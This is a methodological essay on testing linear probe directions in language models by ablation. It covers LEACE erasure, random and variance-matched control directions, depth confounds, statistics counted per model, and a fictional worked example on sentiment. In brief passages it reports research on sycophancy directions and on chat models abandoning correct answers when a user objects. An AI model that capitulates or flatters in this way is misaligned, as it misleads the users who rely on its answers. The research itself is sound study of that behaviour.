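After the LEACE edit, both classes have the same average activation, so any linear score w·h + b has the same average in both. Replacing every score with that average never increases the logistic regression loss, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. Deleting the exact difference-in-means direction also makes the class averages equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest change.

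For K classes, LEACE edits at most K − 1 dimensions. For Parity it would need to edit only one, whereas Jiang's procedure deleted between 23 and 256, so LEACE should do much less unrelated damage. Repeating the Parity experiments with LEACE would be a natural next step.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to compute the averages. In new text, the averages may differ in other directions. In Punglia and colleagues' experiment, retrained probes could still identify the language, even though ten directions are enough to contain all the differences between eleven averages. This is probably because the researchers had computed the averages on a different set of problems.

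### Why Henry and Jiang report different results

Henry reports that deleting a single direction reduced the held-out readability of concepts from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2 but left it unchanged at about 0.95 in gemma-2-2b. The Gemma result matches Jiang's finding that a refitted probe recovers, while the GPT-2 result seems to contradict it. But Henry and Jiang may not have measured the same thing.

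| | Jiang | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four-layer models with 128-dimensional activations, plus small pretrained ones | GPT-2 and gemma-2-2b |
| What the probe reads | Exact task labels with 2, 6 or 11 classes | Whether a passage expresses a concept (2 classes) |
| Deleted direction | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
| Probe after the ablation | Newly trained | Not specified |
| Data | Tens of thousands of labelled positions | 250 pairs of passages per concept in the main corpus |

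Henry takes the figures from a companion study and doesn't specify whether they come from a new probe. The 0.64 and 0.95 must come from a classifier other than the deleted direction at the same layer, which would score every passage zero and give a readability of exactly 0.5. That classifier could be a new probe or one trained before the ablation. If it was trained before, the GPT-2 result resembles the drop that Punglia and colleagues found in their original probes, and it doesn't conflict with Jiang.

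The results could be compatible even if Henry did refit the probe. Deleting an accurately estimated difference-in-means direction should leave little for a new linear probe to find, because it makes the averages nearly equal. Deleting a logistic-regression direction doesn't guarantee this. The estimated direction was stable in GPT-2 but noisy in gemma-2-2b, so deleting it in gemma-2-2b leaves much of the difference between the averages in place.

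Whether a new probe can still read the concept after ablation also depends on how noisy the activations are. Take h = (y, y) again, but let the probe use the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the difference-in-means direction. Deleting it leaves (−0.12y, 0.16y), so the distance between the classes falls to 14% of its original value. A new probe still reads y perfectly, because there is no noise to hide what remains. Jiang's models are close to this case, because they compute exact labels that probes can read almost without error. Passages of ordinary text vary in many other ways, and that variation could easily hide the same 14%.

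A refitted probe also needs enough data to find a faint signal. Henry's main corpus has about 500 passages per concept, fewer than the 768 dimensions of even the smallest GPT-2 model. A new probe trained on so few examples could miss a signal that one trained on tens of thousands would find, so the 0.64 may understate how much of the concept survived.

The two sets of results therefore don't establish a difference between GPT-2 and Jiang's models. A researcher could test for one by deleting each type of direction from the same GPT-2 activations and refitting a probe each time, using several thousand labelled passages. For Gemma, Henry already concludes, as Jiang does, that an ablation can't show what role a concept plays in the model if the concept remains as readable as before.

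## Controls for depth, number of layers and arbitrary directions

A refitted probe shows how much of a concept remains after an ablation, but it doesn't explain the size of the ablation's effect. Ablating an arbitrary direction might have had as large an effect. The ablation may also have looked strong because it covered more layers than the alternative, or because it ended closer to the output. A control ablation tests one of these explanations by keeping the cause it proposes and removing the cause the researcher hypothesized.

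### Random directions

To check whether deleting an arbitrary direction would reduce separation, we can draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution, scale the resulting vector to length one, and delete it at the same single layer as the concept direction. The two ablations then differ only in direction.

Henry ablated ten random directions for each of 472 concept-model pairs. Ablating the concept direction at the handoff layer reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while ablating a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every pair, the concept direction reduced separation more than any of the ten random ones. However, Henry had excluded 21 pairs, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which ablating the concept direction did not reduce separation. Counting those as failures gives a success rate of 472 out of 493, or 96%.

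This rules out the possibility that deleting any direction would have the same effect, but it is a weak test. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a random unit vector and any fixed direction averages 1/d. Henry's models have between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, so 1/d lies between 0.195% and 0.020%. The 0.07% measured for random directions falls inside that range, so it mostly reflects how many dimensions the model has.

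For the same reason, the ratio between the two effects is weak evidence about the concept. Suppose the concept direction removes the same 66% of separation in a model with 512 dimensions and in one with 5,120. Random directions remove about 0.195% in the first and 0.0195% in the second, so the ratio is about 340 in the first and 3,400 in the second. In Henry's data, doubling a model's width roughly doubled the ratio. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* treated the ratio as an effect size and interpreted Gemma's high value as a sign of unusually precise concepts. Henry has withdrawn both interpretations.

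The number of random directions also limits what the test can show for a single pair. If n of N random directions do at least as well as the concept direction, the usual p-value is

p = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

With ten random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a concept direction that beats all ten can't reach p < 0.05. That requires at least 20 draws. Jiang used 500 random directions in some tests, which allows p-values down to 0.002. Correcting for multiple tests requires more draws. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering direction with three kinds of control, using a threshold of 0.01 for the corrected p-value. With 100 draws of each kind, the smallest possible corrected p-value was about 0.03, so they used 320 of each.

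### Directions matched for variance

Activations usually vary much less along a random direction than along a probe's direction. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance, depending on the representation, while random directions averaged between 0.05% and 0.26%. Deleting the learned direction therefore changes the activations much more, which alone might explain a larger drop in accuracy.

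Jiang tested this explanation by drawing 10,000 random directions and keeping the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, usually within 20%. The test covered a small transformer and a small Mamba model, each on Parity and on brackets. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 19% to 69%. Deleting the matched directions lowered it by at most 0.0034% on average, and none of the 200 lowered it as much as the probe's direction in any of the four cases. On brackets, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy more than in Jiang's main results, where it fell by about a third, but the matched directions had so little effect that the conclusion is the same with either figure.

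The matching may have been looser than the 20% band, because Jiang widened the band whenever fewer than 200 directions fell inside it. Few random directions have as much variance as a typical probe direction, so the controls probably often had less variance than the probe. Researchers who use this control should report the variance of the directions they kept.

Three studies construct control directions with realistic variance more directly. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses the difference between two artificial activations drawn with the same covariance as real ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds directions the same way as contrastive ones, but from randomly paired activations, so they lack only the meaning. Luo and colleagues use random combinations of the eight leading principal components of the activations.

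A control direction can also be too similar to the direction it is meant to test. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with a difference-in-means direction. For their strictest control, they took the difference between the two activations in each pair, randomly flipped the sign of each difference, and averaged the results. They scaled all the directions to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real direction changed their sycophancy score by 4.23.

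| Control directions (320 of each) | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that beat the real direction | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the leading components | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The real direction failed the comparison with controls built by randomly flipping the signs of the pair differences, with a corrected p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. But all four controls that beat it had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly the same direction. Each pair's difference already points partly along the real direction, and flipping signs shrinks that part no more than the rest. Scaling the control back up therefore restores much of the overlap, even with more pairs.

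The overlap would matter even more for ablation. Deleting u is the same operation as deleting −u, so a control with a cosine of −0.9 to the concept direction is as close to it as one with a cosine of 0.9. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the squared cosine of the random-sign controls averaged about one third, so deleting one would remove, on average, about a third of the squared distance between the class averages at that layer, compared with 0.02% for a random direction. A concept direction that performs only slightly better than these controls may still be the right one, so the report should include the cosines alongside the p-value.

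### Handoff layers against peak layers

None of these controls tests the choice of layer, because the real and control directions are deleted at the same layer. Henry proposed the handoff layer as a better ablation site than the layer where separation peaks, arguing that the concept's direction is still turning at the peak. To compare them, Henry ablated either the handoff layer or the peak layer in every region of a concept and measured separation at the final layer. Both conditions therefore had the same number of ablation sites.

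Ablating the handoff layers left less separation than ablating the peak layers in 341 of 493 pairs (69.2%). Henry calculated the size of the difference for 23 of the 29 models. In the pairs where ablating the handoff layers left less separation, it left 32.8% on average, compared with 53.2% for the peak layers. In the pairs where ablating the peak layers left less, it left 44.9% on average, compared with 61.8% for the handoff layers. Across all pairs from these 23 models, ablating the handoff layers left 7.8 percentage points less separation on average.

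But the handoff layers also had the advantage of depth described earlier, which could explain their better results even if it didn't matter whether the direction had stopped turning.

### A control with too few layers

Henry's first control for depth compared ablation at a handoff layer with ablation at a non-handoff layer of similar depth. For each pair, Henry took the shallowest handoff layer and looked for the closest non-handoff layer after the end of that layer's region. Ablating the handoff layer left less separation in 361 of 382 pairs, and the average difference across pairs was 41.9 percentage points. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* concluded that the handoff layer was special from an earlier run of this control, in which the advantage was 32.5 points.

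But the two sides were not comparable. The handoff side ablated every region's handoff layer, 2.57 layers on average, while the control ablated only one. The control layer had a mean relative depth of 0.363, because Henry had matched it to the shallowest site, while the deepest handoff layers averaged 0.958.

In the earlier 32-layer toy model, these depths correspond to layers 12 and 31. Ablating layer 12 suppresses 14% of the signal at the output, and ablating layer 31 suppresses all of it. A 41.9-point gap could therefore come from depth alone.

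### One control layer for each site

In the corrected version, Henry chose a separate control layer for each handoff layer, as close to it in depth as possible. Ablating the handoff layers now left less separation than ablating the controls in only 263 of 493 pairs (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456 across models). On average, it left 5.7 percentage points more separation, but this was due to gpt2 and gpt2-medium, where handoff ablation often raised separation. Without those two models, it left 1.9 points less separation than ablating the controls.

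Henry also tried leaving out different sets of problematic models and summarizing each model's results in two ways. One of the eight combinations gave p < 0.05 (p = 0.037). Henry took this as a sign that the remaining advantage was unstable and withdrew the claim that the handoff layer suppresses separation substantially more than other layers at similar depth.

The corrected control also has a weakness. When a region ends at the final layer, there is no later layer to use, so Henry had to take the control from inside the region. This happened at least once in 453 of the 493 pairs. The closest available layer is normally the second-to-last, so the handoff layer still has a small advantage in depth.

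At the other sites, the bias runs the opposite way. The control layer is at least one layer after the handoff layer, and Henry deletes the control layer's own direction there. At the handoff layer, Henry deletes the previous layer's direction, which typically leaves more than half of the distance between the class averages. Both biases affect the 53.3% result, which leaves no evidence for a special layer but doesn't rule one out.

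In 40 pairs, every control came from after the region, and the handoff layers beat the controls in 16 of them. But this subset is inconclusive because 17 of the 40 pairs are from opt-350m, and Henry's stored data for that model lack one layer. A cleaner test would leave out the final layer, delete each layer's own direction on both sides, and compare every handoff layer with both of its neighbours.

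Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, controlled for both the number of ablated heads and their depth. Huang used half of the data to pick the five attention heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for copying a word. On the other half, ablating these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. As controls, Huang ablated 1,000 random sets of five other heads, with the same number from each layer. These lowered it by 0.051 on average, and none had as large an effect as the chosen heads. So neither the number of heads nor their depth explains the effect. This doesn't show that the heads are specific to copying, because ablating them also hurt arithmetic. When Huang tested how much more the ablation hurt copying than arithmetic, the chosen heads were not reliably different from random ones (p = 0.078, and 0.274 with more examples).

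A researcher who has measurements for every layer can instead adjust for depth statistically. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the unembedding to the intermediate layers of Gemma-2-2B and checked whether the layers that already gave the right answer were also the best ones to steer. Both quantities rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Across five types of question, the correlation was 0.78 before Billa controlled for layer index and 0.51 after, although the two figures use different kinds of correlation. For geography questions, the adjusted correlation was no longer significant (p = 0.067). Adjusting for layer index removes only a straight-line trend, so it can fail to remove a depth effect that jumps in the last few layers.

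### Random windows

A method for choosing layers should at least beat random choice. To test this, Henry drew random windows of consecutive layers, each as wide as the handoff ablation, and deleted the concept direction computed at each window. Six models had 30 windows per concept and seven others had 50.

The handoff ablation beat the random windows in 169 of 221 concept-model pairs (76.5%), and its typical effect was 1.68 times as large. It beat them for all 17 concepts in four models, but for only 6 of 17 in each of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and gpt2. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the handoff layers did worse than random windows for most concepts even though they had narrowly beaten the separation-peak layers, with 9 wins in 17.

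The evidence for individual pairs is weak, since only 18.6% of them reached p < 0.05. This control also doesn't hold depth fixed. The windows could fall anywhere after the embedding, so many were probably much shallower than the handoff layers. The comparison is fair for someone who only needs a reasonable layer, but it doesn't show that the handoff layer does better because the direction has stopped turning, since simply ablating late might work as well.

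### Choosing the layer on separate data

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one tends to pick a layer that looked good partly by luck. Henry's method doesn't pick the layer with the largest ablation effect, but it computes the handoff layer from the same passages it later uses to measure that effect.

To check whether this mattered, Henry split each concept's pairs of passages into two halves, using one to choose the handoff layer and the other to find the direction and take the measurement. Henry then repeated the test using the second half for all three steps. The handoff layers beat the peak layers in 112 of 134 concept-model pairs in the first test and 113 in the second.

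The two halves gave the same layer only 55.2% of the time. Since the results were still almost identical, neighbouring layers must work about equally well, which fits the result of the depth-matched control. If Henry ablated every handoff layer, as in the main comparison, the final layer was also ablated whichever half was used to choose the layer, which would make the two results more alike.

The eight models in this test may be unusually favourable, since their win rate was 84%, compared with 69% for the whole corpus. The direction also still came from the same passages used to measure its effect. A stricter design would choose the layer, compute the direction and measure the effect on three separate sets of passages.

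Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used such a three-way split for steering, computing directions on one set of examples, choosing the layer and strength on a second, and testing them unchanged on a third. The gains on the second and third sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, so the chosen settings carried over well to new examples.

### Counting models instead of concepts

Henry's 493 pairs are not independent, because each model is tested on 17 concepts and its results on a few of them often let us guess the rest. The handoff layers did better than the peak layers for all 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, pythia-1.4b, gpt2-large and gpt2-xl, but for only one concept in gpt2 and one in gpt2-medium.

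A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the outcomes for two concepts in the same model have a correlation of ρ, then n pairs with m concepts per model carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pairs. With n = 493, m = 17 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 55. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* treated every pair as independent and reported a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Henry has since dropped it.

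The second version tests models instead, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Henry calculates each model's win rate, subtracts one half, ranks the 29 differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Chance alone would give a sum of about 218. The comparison with peak layers gave 356 out of a possible 435 (p = 0.0013), so that result remains statistically significant, although depth may explain it.

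Henry ran no such test for the random windows. The handoff layers won for most concepts in 10 of 13 models, and a sign test on that count gives a one-sided p-value of 0.046. Without gemma-2-2b, whose directions are too noisy to interpret, the p-value rises to 0.073. The count of 169 wins in 221 pairs looks like much stronger evidence than either p-value.

Even a count of models can change when the experiment is repeated. In the first version, 11 of 13 models with standard multi-head attention favoured the handoff layers, compared with 2 of 7 with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation (p = 0.022). In the second version the counts were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.462). Adding models caused some of the change, but the results for three of the original models also reversed when Henry measured them again. Pythia-160m's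 win rate fell from 59% to 29% with the same number of passages, and Henry could not establish why.

The models are not fully independent either. All 29 were tested on the same passages, and 18 belong to the Pythia, OPT or Qwen2.5 families. Adding a new family to a similar study would be more informative than adding another size of Pythia or ten more concepts.

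## Worked example: judging a sentiment probe in a 32-layer model

This example and its numbers are fictional. A researcher studies a language model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, that continues film reviews. They estimate a difference-in-means direction for sentiment at layer 20, with a split-half cosine of 0.97. They delete this direction at different layers and measure the separation left at layer 31 and the drop in the logit difference between positive and negative words.

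| Ablated layers | Direction deleted | Separation left at layer 31 | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Layer 20's | 60% | 12% |
| 20–22 | Layer 20's | 38% | 25% |
| 22 | Layer 20's | 41% | 23% |
| 30 | Layer 30's | 9% | 31% |
| Same layers | Random | Over 99% | Not measured |

Ablating at layer 30 also shifts the model's word choice on neutral prompts, such as recipes. After the ablation at layer 20, a probe refitted at that layer reaches an AUROC of 0.96, down from 0.98.

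Researchers have run similar experiments on real models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models and also measured its effect with logit differences. When they deleted the direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses the difference between log-probabilities instead, which gives the same number because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from both.

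### The gain from extra layers

Widening the ablation from layer 20 to layers 20–22 lowers the remaining separation by 22 percentage points, from 60% to 38%. But ablating layer 22 alone leaves 41%, so 19 of the 22 points come from ablating two layers later, and the drop is weak evidence that the concept is spread over three layers. Likewise, 11 of the 13 extra points in the logit difference come from ablating later.

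Ablating layers 20 and 21 along with layer 22 adds only 3 points of separation and 2 of logit difference, which could be sampling noise. The researcher can check by resampling the reviews many times and counting how often the wider ablation still has the larger effect. Until then, the result for layer 22 alone is the better one to report, since it is almost as strong and easier to interpret.

The researcher should also repeat the ablation at layer 22 with that layer's own direction. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, removing the original direction leaves 31% of the distance between the class averages at layer 22. Much of the 41% at layer 31 might then be signal that the ablation missed rather than signal restored by later layers.

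Henry proposes a rule for how many consecutive layers to ablate, starting at the handoff layer: three, or only one if the handoff layer's relative depth exceeds 0.85. The rule would therefore prescribe three layers if the handoff were at layer 20 (relative depth 0.63) and one if it were at layer 30 (0.94). In a test on 391 concept-model pairs, the rule switched to one layer in 79. The switch suppressed separation more than ablating three layers did in 60 of those pairs, and the average gain over all 79 was about 4.6 points. In gpt2, it failed to help in 10 of 11 cases. The rule only predicts which width removes more separation, so the researcher can't use it to decide how much weight to give the result at layer 30.

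### Why the largest effect is the weakest evidence

Ablating layer 30 has the largest effect on both measurements, but its position near the output could explain the separation result by itself. In the earlier toy model of restoration, a rate of 8% per layer reproduces the result for layer 20, which has 11 layers after it. Layer 30 has one layer after it, so the same rate predicts 8% of the separation will remain, and the researcher measured 9%. The toy model is only approximate, since it predicts 53% for layer 22, where the researcher measured 41%. Still, the separation result at layer 30 is no reason to think sentiment matters more there.

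The output results support this reading. Moving the cut from layer 20 to 22 removes another 19 points of separation and 11 points of the logit difference. Moving it from layer 22 to 30 removes another 32 points of separation but only 8 points of the logit difference. We would expect this if the model had already turned much of the sentiment into a preference for certain words before layer 30.

Even those 8 points may have little to do with the reviews' sentiment, because the ablation also changes word choice on neutral prompts. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) shows that ablating a direction at the last layer acts as a bias on token scores and can alter unrelated text. That result applies only approximately here, because layer 30 still has one layer after it.

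Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, recommends stating how deep a measurement is relative to the layer where the model's answer settles. The researcher can find that layer by applying the final normalization and the unembedding to each layer's residual stream, as Billa did, and seeing where the preference for "wonderful" over "dreadful" settles. If it settles by layer 27, an ablation at layer 30 is too late to test how the model arrived at that preference.

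### Whether the output is sensitive to the direction

The ablation at layer 22 provides the best evidence about the output. It cuts the logit difference by 23%, and because nine layers follow it, a direct effect on word scores is a less likely explanation than at layer 30. The neutral prompts should go through this ablation too, to check whether it also changes unrelated text.

A 23% cut may not change many answers. If the logit difference averages 4 before the ablation, it falls to about 3.1, and the odds in favour of the right word fall from 55:1 to about 22:1, so the model would still nearly always choose the right word. This is a good reason to measure the logit difference, since Huang found that accuracy is less informative near its floor or ceiling. Tigges and colleagues found a similar gap between logit differences and answers in Pythia-1.4B when they copied the component along the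 difference-in-means direction from one phrase to another with the opposite sentiment. At the best layers, this moved the logit difference by 27.5% on average but reversed the predicted sentiment in only 17.4% of cases.

Deleting random directions barely affected separation, but the researcher didn't measure how it affected the output. The 23% cut therefore shows that the output is sensitive to the sentiment direction, but not that it is more sensitive to this direction than to others with similar variance. The researcher should measure the logit difference under the random ablations and add controls matched for variance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* matches its controls by how much they change the activations, but notes that the changes can still differ in direction and downstream effects.

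A control is more convincing if it has a visible effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting a random direction at all 80 layers of a model changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers but preserved the behaviour under study. The changed wording shows that the code did intervene, which would be in doubt if the control had no effect.

### What the results permit

The refitted probe's AUROC is 0.46 above chance, compared with 0.48 for the original, so sentiment is almost as readable after the ablation as before. This can happen even with a stable direction. At a split-half cosine of 0.97, deleting the direction can still leave enough of the difference between the classes for a new probe to detect.

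The model may therefore still be using sentiment to produce the 77% of the logit difference that survives the ablation at layer 22, or it may be using something else, such as stock phrases that often precede praise. These results can't distinguish these explanations. The researcher also needs to refit the probe at layer 22, because the main output result comes from there.

The data permit this claim:

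> On these reviews, the sentiment direction estimated at layer 20 carries part of the signal that separates positive from negative text, and deleting it at layer 22 lowers the positive-negative logit difference by 23%. The results do not show that the model needs sentiment information, because a new probe at layer 20 can still classify sentiment almost perfectly after the direction is removed.

The words "on these reviews" limit the claim to the inputs tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an intervention supports a claim about its effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism or that the effect will carry over to other inputs. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), deleting an emotion-based direction at every layer lowered sentiment accuracy in three models, while deleting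 random directions did not. The paper claims only to have found a direction in the model's representations, not a circuit.

### The experiment that would test necessity

To test whether the model's output depends on sentiment, the researcher should erase all linearly readable sentiment from the output of layer 20, then compare the change in the logit difference with the change from erasing random subspaces of the same dimension. LEACE is a good eraser for this. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that LEACE passed information control tests in two settings where iterative nullspace projection did not.

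The researcher has to erase sentiment at every token position in the review, because attention in later layers can copy it from earlier tokens. In Tigges and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the lost accuracy came from deleting the sentiment direction at commas alone, where the model had stored a summary of the preceding text. An eraser fitted only on the last token might not remove these summaries. The researcher should fit it on activations from all positions, using separate reviews, and check that new probes fall to an AUROC of about 0.5 at each kind of position.

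If the logit difference then falls close to zero while the random erasures barely change it, the model needs the linearly readable sentiment at layer 20 for this task. If it hardly falls, the model does not need that information at layer 20, although it may still use sentiment in a nonlinear form. Layer 30 would be a poor place for this test because it is too close to the output.

### Reading other people's reports

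The same reasoning applies to published results, which often include only some of these measurements.

| Result | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop only near the output | Few layers remain to restore the signal; the direction overlaps with the unembedding; the ablation and the measurement use the same vector | Run neutral prompts, compare with other layers at similar depth, and find the layer where the model's answer settles |
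| No drop, but a refitted probe succeeds | The concept survives along other directions, which the model may or may not use | Erase the whole readable subspace and compare with random subspaces of the same dimension |
| More than 100% of separation retained | The ablation removed more scatter than distance between the averages; the probed and ablated vectors differ; the layer numbering is off by one | Record and ablate the same vector, then report distance and scatter separately |
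| Larger effect from extra layers | The last cut is closer to the output; less often, the earlier cuts remove something that the last one misses | Ablate the last layer of the window alone, with its own direction |

A null result can also come from a poor direction rather than from anything about the model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for directions that predict when a chat model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, and deleting it reduced these reversals by 4.8 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.710, just above their threshold of 0.70, and deleting the direction had no detectable effect.

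Aamir and Bin Adil report what readers need to make this distinction, including the exact points in each layer where they deleted the direction. They also found that using 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed about one outcome label in ten. These changes may partly cancel out, but they are frequent enough to matter when the effect is only 4.8 points.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined a small, non-random sample of ten interpretability papers and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. For probing with ablation, one such assumption is that the ablation removes the whole concept. Refitting a probe after the ablation tests this directly.

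A report on a probe ablation should state:

- the tensor: which vector the researchers probed and ablated, whether it comes before or after normalization, and at which token positions
- the direction: how they estimated it, on which data, at which layer, and with what split-half cosine
- the layers: every ablation site, the number of layers in the model, and whether numbering starts at the embedding or the first layer
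- the width: how many consecutive layers they ablated, and whether each used its own direction
- the measurement point: the layer or output where they measured the effect, the metric and the numerical precision
- the controls: random and variance-matched directions, comparison layers at the same depth, and the effect of each on the same metric
- the refit: a new probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, at every ablated layer
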